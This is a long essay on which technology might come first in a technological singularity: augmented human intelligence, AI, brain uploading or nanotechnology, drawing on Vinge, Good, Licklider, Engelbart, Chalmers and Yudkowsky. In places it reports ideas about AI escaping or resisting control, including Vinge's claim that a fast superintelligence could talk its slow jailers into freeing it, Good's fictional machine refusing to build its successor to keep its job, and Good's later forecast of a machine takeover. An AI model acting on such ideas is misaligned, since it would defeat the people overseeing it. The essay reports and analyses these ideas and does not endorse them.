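# Whether augmented human intelligence would come before artificial intelligence and other transformative technologies in a singularity

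## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technological progress, and after which forecasts based on human experience stop working. People who expect a singularity disagree about what will cause it. Many expect it to be artificial intelligence (AI). Others expect people to make themselves more intelligent first, through better computers, drugs, genetic selection or brain implants, and some expect researchers to copy a human brain into software. Part of the disagreement is about whether some of these technologies are too hard for people to develop without first enhancing themselves.

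### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its present meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) requires an intelligence greater than ours, a condition that matters for any argument about which technology would come first. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in human history decades earlier, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress getting faster. Vinge thought faster progress without greater intelligence would only produce technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. A world of miraculous factories run by ordinary people would therefore not be a singularity in his sense.

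The claim about forecasting has a simple illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does. (A weaker player can still guess who will win, so the limit on prediction need not be total.)

Most writers have in mind a mechanism called the intelligence explosion, a term from the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers mostly call a mind of this kind a "superintelligence".

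In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself. He sets aside a looser use, for any rapid change with unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Vinge's and Good's terms are still worth keeping apart, because a technology might raise intelligence above the human level without setting off an explosion.

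Whether a runaway follows depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It takes off if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Chalmers describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence lets the next generation gain only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on, the total gain will level off at about 21%.

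The first system in this mechanism does not have to be a machine. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's reply to commentators and his second paper with that main title, defines the explosion by generations of "intelligent systems", each creating more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky's example for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a group of people with computers wired to their brains, who use their improved minds to design the next version of the wiring.

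### Augmentation as opposed to artificial intelligence

Intelligence augmentation (IA), which Vinge calls intelligence amplification, is any means of increasing what people can do intellectually while they remain part of the system. In AI, the machine does the thinking and no person needs to be involved.

The category is wide, and some philosophers would divide it. Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, point out that a calculator does a person's multiplication without making them better at mathematics. They reserve "enhancement" for interventions that alter how a person functions, beyond the normal range, and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that also includes helpful tools. The calculator is tool augmentation, which leaves the brain as it was. A drug that improved memory would be biological enhancement, which changes the brain or its development.

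The answer also depends on definitions. Chalmers stipulates that a person whose thinking relies on non-biological parts, such as a brain implant, counts as an artificial system. If that person became intelligent enough, Chalmers would class the result as AI of greater than human level, while Vinge would class it as augmentation. They could therefore agree about every event and still disagree about which came first. Chalmers avoids a related problem by fixing the human level at current human standards, since enhanced people are presumably still human and could otherwise never exceed it.

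### The candidate technologies

Tool augmentation is the oldest and most familiar candidate. Today, for example, clinical decision-support software helps doctors reach a diagnosis. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work. Networks also count as tool augmentation, and in 1993 Vinge thought the Internet was moving faster than any other project of this sort.

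The physicist Stephen Hsu describes an example of biological enhancement in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. During in vitro fertilization, a clinic can sequence an embryo's DNA from a single cell, which lets parents choose among embryos by their genes. Hsu expects direct editing of embryonic DNA to follow. Any benefits would come only when the children grow up.

A brain–computer interface (BCI) passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, through implanted electrodes or sensors outside the skull. Erler and Müller cite people with paralysis who control tablet computers by thought. Most BCIs only read signals from the brain. Those that also stimulate it were still at the research stage when Erler and Müller wrote.

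Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Nobody has done this to a person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a proposed procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Image-recognition software would map the connections between neurons, and a large computer would run the map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thinks the procedure would require very advanced equipment but no deep new theory.

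Programmers might create AI by writing an intelligent program by hand, setting up a system that learns from data, or breeding programs through variation and selection. An early and clear success of machine learning is AlphaZero, a Google program that plays only chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, all better than any person. The language models now in everyday use also come from machine learning, and they handle a much wider range of tasks.

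The last candidate is molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place atoms or molecules precisely. The usual example is a "nanofactory", a device that would build finished products from molecular parts. Unlike the other candidates, nanotechnology adds no intelligence by itself. It is on the list because its supporters have long argued about where it would come in the order. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* calls "which will happen first" a perennial question that people had discussed at the institute's meetings since its first conference.

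### Three meanings of "first"

A technology may come first in the sense that people adopt it before its rivals. It may be the first to exceed the best unaided people at mental tasks generally, including science and judgement as well as chess and arithmetic. Or it may be the first to drive its own improvement, with each version doing most of the work of producing the next.

The computer workstation was in use as a tool for thought long before anybody could upload a brain or edit an embryo, but the case that it made anyone superhuman across the board is weak. In 1993 Vinge suggested that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Even if this conjecture was right, a written test samples only a small part of what clever people do. Someone with a workstation can ace the test and still be worse than a great mathematician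 with a pencil at finding a new theorem.

Whether the workstation drove its own improvement is a closer call. Engineers did use computers to design better computers. The Foresight Institute piece gives a first-hand account of a 1990s program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they were to carry out, but a person still had to decide what those instructions should be. For decades the workstation contributed to the design of its successors, but people directed the work, so its role fell well short of driving the improvement.

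An uploaded copy of an ordinary person's brain, run at high speed, might count as the first superhuman intelligence for Vinge but not for Chalmers. Vinge would call it superhuman, though only "weakly" so, and he doubts that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence at all. He also observes that making the copy more accurate does not by itself make it more intelligent.

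A technology could also drive its own improvement before it exceeds people in all areas. Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion does not require a general measure of intelligence, only a capacity that helps create systems with more of that capacity, such as programming ability. A system that was excellent at writing better programming systems but mediocre at much else could in principle start the process.

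Many disagreements about which comes first disappear once each side says which meaning it intends. One person may say that augmentation has already won because scientists have worked with computers for generations, while another replies that AI will win because no computer-assisted scientist has yet become superhuman. Both may be right, since the first is talking about use and the second about exceeding people. Bostrom's views also sound contradictory until the meanings are separated. In The Conversation, he hopes that people will enhance their own biology first, but expects machines to overtake the enhanced people because the limits of computing hardware are far above those of any brain. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a summary of his book, biological enhancement might produce a weak superintelligence on its own and might also speed up AI and uploading.

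Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Vinge thinks augmentation is probably the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, but people who expect AI to get there first deny this.

### Why the order matters

Vinge argues that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would have a comparable advantage over humans, so the first one would probably do most of the inventing afterwards. If AI came first, it might design the brain interfaces and the nanofactories, or people might never get them, whereas augmented people would build the AI themselves if they came first.

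Bostrom's preference for enhancing people follows from this. He concedes in The Conversation that more capable people would reach machine superintelligence sooner, but he thinks they would probably manage the transition better. The Foresight Institute piece starts from a similar worry but ranks the technologies differently. It takes up the old complaint that giving humanity powerful new technology is like giving loaded guns to children, and accepts that nanotechnology could easily end up as weapons. It compares building a good AI to giving the children an adult. That is a reason to want AI before nanotechnology, but it depends heavily on the AI being well built.

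Vinge had hoped that augmentation would be safer but could not convince himself of it, since it might give enormous power to a small elite with all the old human instincts for competition. Chalmers gives a reason to think that any lead for augmented people would be temporary. He argues that brain tissue is slow and its architecture may limit what it can do, so enhancement that keeps a biological core is likely to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. The order matters most if the first technology to arrive gets a long head start, and much less if several arrive within a few years of one another or if improvement is slow.

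### The design-limit argument and a case that fits no category

The question is whether the design-limit argument is correct. According to this argument, some technologies, such as superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology, are too complex for unaided people to design, so people must augment their own intelligence before those technologies can exist.

Much depends on what "unaided" means. Hsu, in Nautilus, worries that today's minds may be unable to understand the inner workings of an advanced AI, and his remedy is people with better brains. The Foresight Institute piece reports that Drexler's answer for nanotechnology was automated design software, and remarks that human designers with pencil and paper would have no chance with today's complex engineered systems. The claim is much bolder if only changes to the brain count as augmentation. If design software counts too, the argument is already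 true of an ordinary microprocessor and gives no reason to expect genetically enhanced people before AI.

Design software also raises a problem for the whole classification, because some cases count as both augmentation and AI. Vinge noted that advances in AI often have uses in augmentation, and vice versa. In Nautilus, Hsu describes a loop in which better minds invent better machine learning, and the machine learning helps to find the genes that make for better minds. The hardest case to classify is engineers using an AI system to help write the software for its successor. This is tool augmentation, because the engineers remain part of the system, but it is also AI helping to improve AI.

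Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides that second process into three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, computer chip technology, or chip production. The software loop would probably be the first to run automatically, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. But people might hand over the work in such a loop gradually. They might stop writing code while still choosing the goals, or keep approving results they no longer fully understand. It is hard to say at which of these steps augmented people become supervisors of an AI that improves itself.

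## Good's view: human–machine teams first, then the machine

Good described a handover of this kind in his paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, which he finished in May 1964 and which writers date to 1965 or 1966. People mostly quote its paragraph about the "last invention". Vinge quotes that paragraph and then, after an ellipsis, a forecast from the end of the paper, omitting Good's views on what would happen before the machine existed. Good thought the best intellectual work in the meantime would perhaps come from people working very closely with computers, and he expected their successes to attract money for further development.

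### The last invention

In the well-known paragraph, Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better than any person at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concludes that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph often drop this condition.

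Good's definition does not by itself show that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good comes closest to filling this gap when he discusses a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. But his argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, so it leaves open whether people would have to augment themselves before they could build one.

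An earlier version of Good's view leaves almost no room for augmentation. In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory, mostly about the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form new concepts without precise programming. Near the end of the printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

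Good's lecture does not describe a period of teamwork between people and computers. Good recommended more work on simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He used the word "symbiosis" for a combination of an ordinary computer and partly random networks, with no person involved.

### Who would pay for the machine

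In August 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He said Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

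Good gives no calculation for the doubling. In an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he made an even more optimistic guess. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would multiply the expense, but going from an ordinary baby to a "baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. In a note, he considered the objection that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, which might be why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a person top-heavy, which would not be a problem for a machine.

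I think it is fair to call this suggestive at best.

The time evolution took is a poor guide to engineering costs, and within a couple of years Good raised his estimate of the extra cost of ultraintelligence over human-level intelligence from a small percentage to double. The estimate still matters for the order of events. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as human-level intelligence, whoever pays for a human-level machine will probably soon pay for an ultraintelligent one, and people will not work alongside human-level machines for long.

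Good then estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. C. F. Carter had written, in a work on economic growth, that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, or £10<sup>17</sup>, which he called a "megakeynes". He warned that the value could be positive or negative, because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

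The cost was tiny by comparison, but still far more than Good expected anyone to pay. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would take about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, which was less than 1% of the bill at the exchange rate of the time. He remarked that even that much might be difficult to obtain without first building the machine.

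### Teams in the meantime

Good partly answers this problem in the next passage, on human–machine teams. He noted that some people called the close relationship between person and machine "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical". He traced one version of the idea to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

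His example is chess. He was the Cambridgeshire champion in 1939 (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). Good thought a chess player could already use a computer quite effectively in Newman's way, and would do much better with programs written for close cooperation from the start. The machine is faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while the person has more imagination.

He then weakens the human side of this bargain. A large part of imagination in chess can become routine, since many ideas that require imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. A program that contained enough of this routine might seem imaginative even to the person who wrote it, and Good thought that similar comments applied to other kinds of thinking. So the division of labour is not stable. Whenever somebody works out how to turn a piece of imagination into routine, the machine can take over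 that piece and the person has less left to contribute. (AlphaZero plays its superhuman chess without a human partner.)

Good expected that what these teams achieved "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development. He does not say what the grants would develop, but he probably means the machine, because he has just discussed its price and goes straight on to the speed of future components and the number of neurons in the brain. The teams would show funders what a modest amount of machine assistance could do before anyone had to pay for a whole artificial brain.

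### Licklider's interim

Licklider had already described partnership as a temporary stage. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* he concedes, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, that machines alone will dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Writing in 1960, Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

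Licklider had high hopes for the partnership because of a 1957 study of his own working habits. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and doing calculations. In one case he spent several hours putting six experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a computer had taken over that 85%, he could have done six to seven times as much thinking in the same hours. Licklider was the only subject and admitted that the sampling was inadequate, so the figure is weak evidence. But the study illustrates how a computer could be a valuable partner long before it could think for itself.

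Licklider also noticed a less equal arrangement in some large information and control systems, where the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He didn't call this symbiosis, because the people were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. If Good was right that imagination gradually turns into routine, a real partnership could become this arrangement without anyone deciding that it should.

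Both papers mention 1980. The Air Force group thought machines might start to manage without people around then, while Good expected people and machines together to have done enough by then to impress funders. Good also thought this partnership would help bring about AI, whereas Licklider says only that people would work with computers until AI was good enough to replace the partnership.

### How the forecasts fared

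Good's dates were wrong. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if it came within the next century at all. That put it between about 1972 and 1988. In his 1962 chapter he guessed 1978. In the later paper he was more cautious, claiming only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, Good still placed a machine takeover in the future. The paper had opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, and Good now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

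Good had earlier made the opposite mistake. He told Banks he had once thought a single computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

Good was more accurate about the method. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to gain much of its knowledge through reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language very well, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly. No ultraintelligent machine exists yet to test this prediction, but today's language models fit the description fairly well.

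The missed dates suggest that Good underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. They are much weaker evidence against the order he predicted, because a delay only lengthens the period in which people work with less capable machines.

### What comes first on this view

Good was clearly right that human–machine teams would come into use before ultraintelligent machines. Such teams might also be the first to exceed the best unaided people, at least at particular feats. But Good expects runaway improvement only from the machine. An ultraintelligent machine could take over the whole job of designing its successor, whereas a person who uses a computer to help build a better one still has the same brain.

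In Good's 1965 paper, the human–machine teams supply encouragement and money for building the machine. Good never claims that unaided people would be unable to design it, so his argument differs from the design-limit argument. He might have been willing to skip the teams if he had been offered enough funding at the time.

The financial link also depends on how useful an unfinished machine is. Good supposed in 1958 that a mechanical brain would be nearly useless below a critical size. If so, human–machine teams would have results to show a funder, while the builders of the brain would not. But people already pay to use language models that fall short of ultraintelligence, often as assistants in their own work. Partnership therefore helps pay for more capable AI, but more through sales and investment than through the grants Good had in mind.

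Good once considered a stronger augmentation-first view. In the 1962 chapter he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but mostly uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosive development in the sciences and arts would then lie with specially bred men and women. He added that the ceiling might last only until these bred geniuses attacked the problem. This is an early form of the design-limit argument, in which biological enhancement has to come before AI. Good did not think this step would be needed, because he considered it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist.

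## Vinge's view: augmenting people is the easier road

In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought that people combined with computers might become superhumanly intelligent, and that this would probably be easier than building an AI. Good's paper had also recommended human–machine teams, but gave them a smaller role. Vinge had left that passage out of his essay, and found it when he reread Good's paper while annotating the essay ten years later.

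### Four paths and a date range

In the original 1993 version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers might become so close that users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge uses the term "intelligence amplification" mainly for networks and interfaces, which he thought people overlooked because they seemed more mundane than AI.

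Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline for a forecast of "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it.

The forecast rests mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in 10 to 40 years (between 2002 and 2032). One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million,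 so a 25-year window looks rather narrow.

Vinge thought AI would take more than powerful hardware. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. Although he does not spell this out, augmentation has an advantage here because an augmented person already has a brain, so the computer can be useful long before it is as powerful as one.

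### The hard problems that evolution has solved

Vinge thinks augmentation is very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than "pure AI". His main argument is that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people. Someone who augments a person starts with a mind that works, while AI developers would have to work out what people really are and then build machines that "are all of that".

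Vinge offers two precedents, which he calls conjectural. A. G. Cairns-Smith speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit one another, is a great driving force in evolution. Both ideas make it more plausible that a new kind of mind could grow out of an old one. But Cairns-Smith's idea is an uncomfortable precedent for people who hope to stay part of the system, because biological life evidently stopped needing the crystals.

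The argument also assumes that AI developers must first work out what people are. Machine learning has made this doubtful, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing without a theory of how the writers' minds work. They too are starting from problems that evolution and human culture have already solved, because the text contains many of the results. Vinge came to expect something like this. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he predicted that programmers would turn to biological models, and he described programming as an exercise in evolution, embryology or teaching, the last of which doesn't require knowing what a mind is.

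### A research programme for augmentation

Vinge wanted researchers to treat work on networks and interfaces as just as profound as AI research, though he did not want less funding for AI. He proposed a list of projects, most of which an ordinary computer science department could have started in 1993.

Several of them would involve a person in work that programmers usually left to a machine alone. One example is hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making small changes and keeping those that improve the result. Vinge suggested displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search. Chess programs could already beat almost everybody, and he asked how a person might use that power to play even better. He thought admitting human–computer teams to tournaments could help augmentation research as much as admitting computers had helped AI. (By 2003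 the grandmaster Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players.) Vinge also wanted artists to work more closely with graphics programs, and he complained that decision-support systems were too "oracular", because they gave users information without taking enough guidance in return.

Other projects would combine people with each other. Vinge wanted software for local networks that would make a team more effective than its members, perhaps with its own "Rules of Order". The software might keep a meeting on its subject and separate the members' expertise from their egos. He also thought the Internet might bring about the singularity before anything else on the list. His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. He believed the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity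 without this "group mind". USENET is a good example of a network doing what no member could do alone, but swapping technical advice is a long way from superhuman intelligence.

Vinge also proposed direct connections between computers and nerves, and interfaces that people could use without sitting at a desk, which smartphones now provide. His most speculative project was to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He expected no augmentation from the first years of this research, but thought it might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". None of his projects involves drugs or genes, so he says little about the biological path after the opening list.

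### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster. He uses this idea to argue that nobody could safely lock up a superintelligence. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your thought would take about half a minute of their time. You would have plenty of opportunity to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

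Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admits that it is hard to describe precisely. Running a dog's mind faster would not produce it, but cleverly rewiring that mind and then running it faster might. He expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem.

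Vinge does not say which augmentation would lead to which kind of mind, but his definitions suggest some answers. Biological enhancement could not make nerve cells work anywhere near a million times faster. If it led to superhuman intelligence, it would be by changing how the brain is built, as with the rewired dog. The result might be strongly superhuman, though a modest improvement in memory would not qualify.

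Computer tools mostly offer speed, and only for part of the work. Even a computer that did all of Licklider's preparatory work instantly would have made him less than seven times as productive. To approach Vinge's factor of a million, the computer would also have to do the thinking, and it would then be hard to call the result augmentation.

Networks add minds without making any of them faster, so they do not fit the definition of weak superhumanity. They are not obviously strongly superhuman either while their users communicate by speech and writing. A very close interface is a better candidate because it might let people exchange thoughts much faster. In Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a computer link raises a chimpanzee to human intelligence. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he lists the story as an example of where interface research might end. Such a link might do something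 comparable for a person, but so far it exists only in fiction.

These problems make the "easier road" less attractive than it first looks. Augmentation starts with a mind that evolution has already built, which helps most when people leave that mind alone and give it better tools. But such tools seem unlikely to produce strong superhumanity by themselves. Changing the structure of the mind might, but that requires knowing a good deal about what people are, which augmentation was supposed to make unnecessary.

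### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The engineer Douglas Engelbart worked out a detailed plan for tool augmentation three decades before Vinge's essay. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that everyone relies on language, artifacts such as pencils and computers, methods of working, and training in how to use them to solve complex problems. He called the combination of person and aids the H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained".

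Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, because he did not want to make people themselves more intelligent. He changed his mind after concluding that intelligence comes from organisation. Evolution organised nerve cells into a mind, and language and tools add further levels of organisation. The system of person, language and tools can therefore be more intelligent than the person alone, even though the person's native intelligence stays the same. This is close to Vinge's argument about building on what evolution has done. Engelbart concluded from his own reasoning that researchers did not have to wait until they understood the mind, or until computers became bigger, faster or more intelligent.

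To show how a simple tool might matter, he describes a writing machine with a pen-like reader that copies passages from old drafts. Writers who could rearrange a draft quickly could write down their thoughts in any order and sort them later. They could then handle more complicated material, which might lead them to keep better files and take on more complicated projects. In this way, one improvement can make others worthwhile throughout a person's work.

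Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. Programs have an unambiguous form that computers can process, and it is easy to check whether a program works. The researchers would also be writing programs themselves, so they could use whatever they invented. The plan went roughly as follows:

1. A group of four to six people gets a computer with a display and borrows its first methods from existing fields, including psychology and AI.
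2. The group builds simple tools for composing and rearranging text and other symbols, and works up towards tools for the kind of programming that its own research requires.
3. The members check whether the tools help them to write a working program, or to find the faults in an existing one, more quickly.
4. They adopt the tools that help and use them to build better ones.
5. Once this has clearly worked, one group continues to improve the researchers' own tools while another turns the results into systems for outside users.

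Engelbart described the toolmakers as lifting themselves "by the bootstraps", hence the name bootstrapping. He wanted the early tools to be quick and rough, because a carefully engineered tool might become obsolete as soon as the group had learned a little more.

Bootstrapping resembles Good's intelligence explosion because each product improves the people who make the next one. Engelbart thought the research could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". But he compared the gains he expected with those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, which would be an enormous change but not a singularity. Each round also takes time because people have to learn the new tools and methods, and they start the next round with the same brains.

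Engelbart had no measurements to show how large the gains would be. His most impressive figure comes from a character in a fictional demonstration, who says that three augmented people working together might be ten times as effective as three similar people without the system.

### Whether a head start is enough

A working mind is a good starting point only if somebody can extend it. A programmer who inherits a large working program that nobody understands may find it easier to write a new one than to add a feature, and the brain presents a similar difficulty. Vinge thought it would be far harder to add a high-bandwidth connection to the brain than to use a path already there. This led him to the embryo experiments, in which the connection would be present while the brain was forming. But that approach gives up much of the head start, because adults could not benefit from it and researchers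 would have to wait for each subject to grow up before they knew how well it had worked.

Engelbart's approach avoids this difficulty because it does not alter the brain. It is also easy to automate. Programming was a good first task for augmentation because it uses unambiguous text and has a simple test of success, and the same features make it a convenient task for training an AI. Even in Engelbart's fictional demonstration, the computer at one point takes "the executive seat" and asks the user questions. A group that followed his plan today would naturally use AI to write some of its tools, so its bootstrapping could gradually turn into AI improving AI.

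Vinge expected advances in AI and augmentation to help each other, and the Internet is an example. He valued it as a tool that combined people and computers, and it became a powerful one. It also supplied much of the text that developers later used to train language models.

If progress in each field speeds up the other, the easier road may not reach superhuman intelligence first. Augmented researchers would probably use some of their extra ability to build AI. Which approach got there first would then depend on which could keep improving for longer. In 1993 only augmentation had a generally intelligent system to build on. AI developers now have language models with a wide range of abilities, and they can copy, retrain and test these models in ways that nobody could try on a person. Vinge's argument is therefore somewhat weaker now, even if it was right in 1993.

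### Vinge's later lists

When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, he did not comment on the claim that augmenting people is the easier road, and he said that his estimate of 2005 to 2030 still seemed reasonable. He added that biological enhancement also depended indirectly on computer hardware.

Vinge's lists of paths changed more than his dates. In April 2005, he listed AI, the Internet, close interfaces and a new candidate, a world full of small networked processors, but left out biology. In a September talk, he included biology again, as a second way to achieve intelligence amplification. He no longer claimed in that talk that augmentation was easier, and gave other reasons for favouring it. He said that thousands of researchers were already working on it, and that it might help people keep up as the runaway approached. It might not slow the transition, he said, but it could allow "some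 thoughtful consideration and control".

He returned to the subject in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he set out five scenarios and thought any of them could happen by 2030. He now separated biomedical enhancement from augmentation through interfaces, and he called the network of small processors "Digital Gaia". In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge imagines researchers trying variations on a general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. This sounds much more like an AI project than an attempt to augment people, who need time to heal, learn or grow up. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* likewise reports that Vinge expected AI to drive the transformation, though Brand is summarizing a talk, not quoting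 Vinge.

By 2010 Vinge had shifted his emphasis away from people. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference, he listed AI, intelligence amplification, networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia, and said that all four were developing at once and affecting one another. He still expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, but he thought enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on human-centred possibilities, which were only part of the range. He also remarked, when discussing amplification, that biological life "doesn't have legs". He didn't explain this in the notes, but he probably meant that biology could not go as far as machines. His comment on networks supports this reading, since he said they could include only a few billion people, while the machines had much more room to improve.

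Vinge still saw some advantage in being there first. He thought people and their near-term enhancements could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. This is more modest than his 1993 claim, because augmented people could keep up for a while without ever becoming the first superhuman intelligence.

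## The view that artificial intelligence comes first

By 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky was predicting the opposite order to Vinge's. In a message headed "Re: Singularity", Yudkowsky (1998) called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon" because each round of improvement takes two stages. People invent a technology, which then has to make people more intelligent before they can invent a better one. An AI that could redesign itself would need only one stage. Yudkowsky had written guides to enhancement by brain surgery, but he thought the methods needed years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. He expected the singularity to come from AI, though a few specialists (presumably enhanced ones) might write the last lines of its code.

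### Why a brain is hard to improve

Yudkowsky (2008) made the case at greater length in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He addresses people who are nervous about AI and would prefer that humans become superhumanly intelligent first. He asks them to work out whether this is possible before deciding whether it is desirable, so that they do not become attached to an option they never had.

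Yudkowsky's argument starts with the fact that natural selection did not favor brains that were easy to modify, whether by a surgeon or by their owner. The brain's parts adapted to one another and work only within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. Making a person more intelligent might therefore also drive that person mad. He thinks the danger grows as the brain moves further from its ancestral design.

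This argument is more convincing for large changes than for small ones. People already differ a great deal in intelligence, and most of the cleverest are sane, so it must be possible to improve an average brain somewhat without damaging it. Nobody knows how far a brain could be safely improved beyond the level of the cleverest people.

Yudkowsky argues that to make a mind much more intelligent, engineers would need to know in detail what the brain's main functions are and how they contribute to intelligence, and that they could use the same knowledge to build an AI. His main example is a person whose brain has been scanned into a computer, which would also take far more computing power than an AI needs. If he is right, augmentation doesn't have the head start Vinge gives it, because by the time engineers know enough to extend a mind, others can build an AI.

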